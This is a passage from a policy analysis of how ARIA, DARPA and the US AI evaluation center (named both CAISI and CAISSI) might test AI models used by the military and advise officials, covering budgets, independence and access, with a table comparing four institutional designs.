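ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It has put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would focus on making society more resilient. An older version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* had promised "the safety standards we need for transformational AI".

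These look like good research decisions. Continuing to pay for AI that would soon be available commercially would have wasted money, and few grant agencies could have stopped so quickly. But such quick changes of direction would be much less welcome in an adviser. An official who asked the program in 2024 whether to require gatekeepers would have found it working mainly on something else two years later. Nobody had shown that gatekeepers were a bad idea, and ARIA had decided only that it could do more good elsewhere.

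Being a civilian agency also doesn't solve the problem of what happens after a program ends. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann lists the upkeep of its open-source tools among the program's unanswered questions. DARPA had the same difficulty with Armory. But ARIA makes the tools open by default, so outsiders can check them and continue the work.

Britain can let ARIA change direction because a separate body, the AI Security Institute, tests AI. An American copy of ARIA without such a partner would duplicate much of DARPA's work, and another body would still have to give the advice. Its staff would also know less about military systems. A researcher at a civilian agency might never learn that the Army was using a faulty model, let alone get permission to test it. Such an agency would suit alignment researchers who won't take military money, but it would do little to help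 an official who has to decide about a model on a classified network.

### Testing and advice at CAISSI

CAISI could do the testing and advising while DARPA only supplied the methods. Its duties suit this role better than those of any other existing civilian body. According to NIST, it leads unclassified evaluations, makes voluntary agreements with AI companies, and works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. It also looks for hidden malicious behavior in foreign models. It is already a partner in AI Forge, so its staff could follow a new test's development from the start instead of receiving the test at the end.

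CAISSI already takes tests from outside suppliers. In October 2026, through a partnership with the center, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A DARPA-funded university team could presumably supply a test for hidden errors in the same way. CAISSI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support evaluations of AI at the time of purchase. A similar agreement with the Department's AI office would put DARPA's methods to regular use.

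CAISSI is in poor condition, however. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while DARPA's 2026 budget averages nearly $12 million a day. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director.

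The center has also stopped publishing its research, according to the same report, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its safety reports on AI systems. It still issues guidance. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't otherwise do. But an official deciding about a particular model needs test results, and the guidance only covers how to test.

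Free methods from DARPA would be expensive for such a small center to maintain. If keeping one test up to date takes three people, at an assumed $300,000 each per year including overhead, ten tests would take $9 million of CAISSI's $10 million. DARPA would have to send money with its methods, or Congress would have to raise the center's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it.

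CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The Associated Press later reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others say the move could bring the center more attention and money. Both are possible, because working more closely with the President's staff would give the center more access to the President and give the staff more influence over what the center tells him.

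A more basic weakness, which neither a generous budget nor a respected director would fix, is that CAISI's evaluations are unclassified and depend on agreements that companies may decline to make. It could find that the public version of a model invents part numbers, but it couldn't tell whether the version on an Army network does the same, or what happens to orders that contain them. It would need the Department's permission to find out, and none of the duties on NIST's list gives it a right of access. CAISI is also supposed to promote American AI abroad and resist burdensome foreign regulation, which is in tension with publishing bad news about American models.

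### The designs against the six tests

| Test | Advisory group at DARPA | Permanent adviser | Agency outside defense | CAISSI with DARPA's methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | Good: leading scientists work on a problem for weeks | Fair: it needs engineers who can repeat DARPA's experiments | Good: specialist directors choose the teams | Fair: it knows how to test models but has lost staff |
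| Continuity | Poor: DARPA can cancel the contract | Good: it has its own budget and a notice period | Poor: programs end and change direction | Fair: its parent institute is permanent, but its directors have not stayed |
| Independence | Fair: it may choose its members, but not its sponsor | Fair: it is separate from DARPA but still inside the Department | Good: it has no weapons to field | Fair: it doesn't buy weapons, but the White House is close |
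| Access to real systems | Fair: members have clearances but see what the sponsor shows them | Good: contracts guarantee tests of the version in use | Poor: it has no right to see military systems | Poor for classified systems: its access is voluntary and its evaluations unclassified |
| Route to decision-makers | Poor: advice stops at DARPA unless the director forwards it | Good: owners must reply by a deadline | Poor: no official has to respond | Fair: it can reach civilian buyers, but the Army need not answer |
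| Openness of results | Poor: most of JASON's reports are restricted | Fair: it can publish summaries and counts | Good: tools are open by default | Fair: guidance is public, but safety reports have stopped |

The permanent adviser rates best partly because it is still only a proposal. It is rated as if people will follow its written terms, while the others are rated on what happened to real organizations after quarrels, budget requests and changes of leadership. JASON would also have looked excellent in 1960 if judged only by its plans. A fairer comparison might lower the adviser's ratings for continuity and independence by a step, but the adviser would still lead on access and on reaching the people who decide.

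Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because the importance of each test depends on the system. For a chatbot that civilian agencies use, openness matters a great deal and access is fairly easy to arrange, so CAISSI is the natural choice. Access matters more for a model on a Secret network, because even an independent adviser has little to offer without being able to examine the system.

The second and fourth designs could work together. CAISSI would test the public version of each new model with methods from DARPA, and the permanent adviser would check whether the results hold for the version on military networks. If CAISSI lost its director again, the adviser could still run the tests. If the Department underfunded the adviser, CAISSI's results would still exist outside the Department. The Secretary could start this with a written agreement between DARPA, CAISSI and the AI office,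 but the next Secretary could cancel it. Only Congress could provide a separate budget and a guaranteed notice period.
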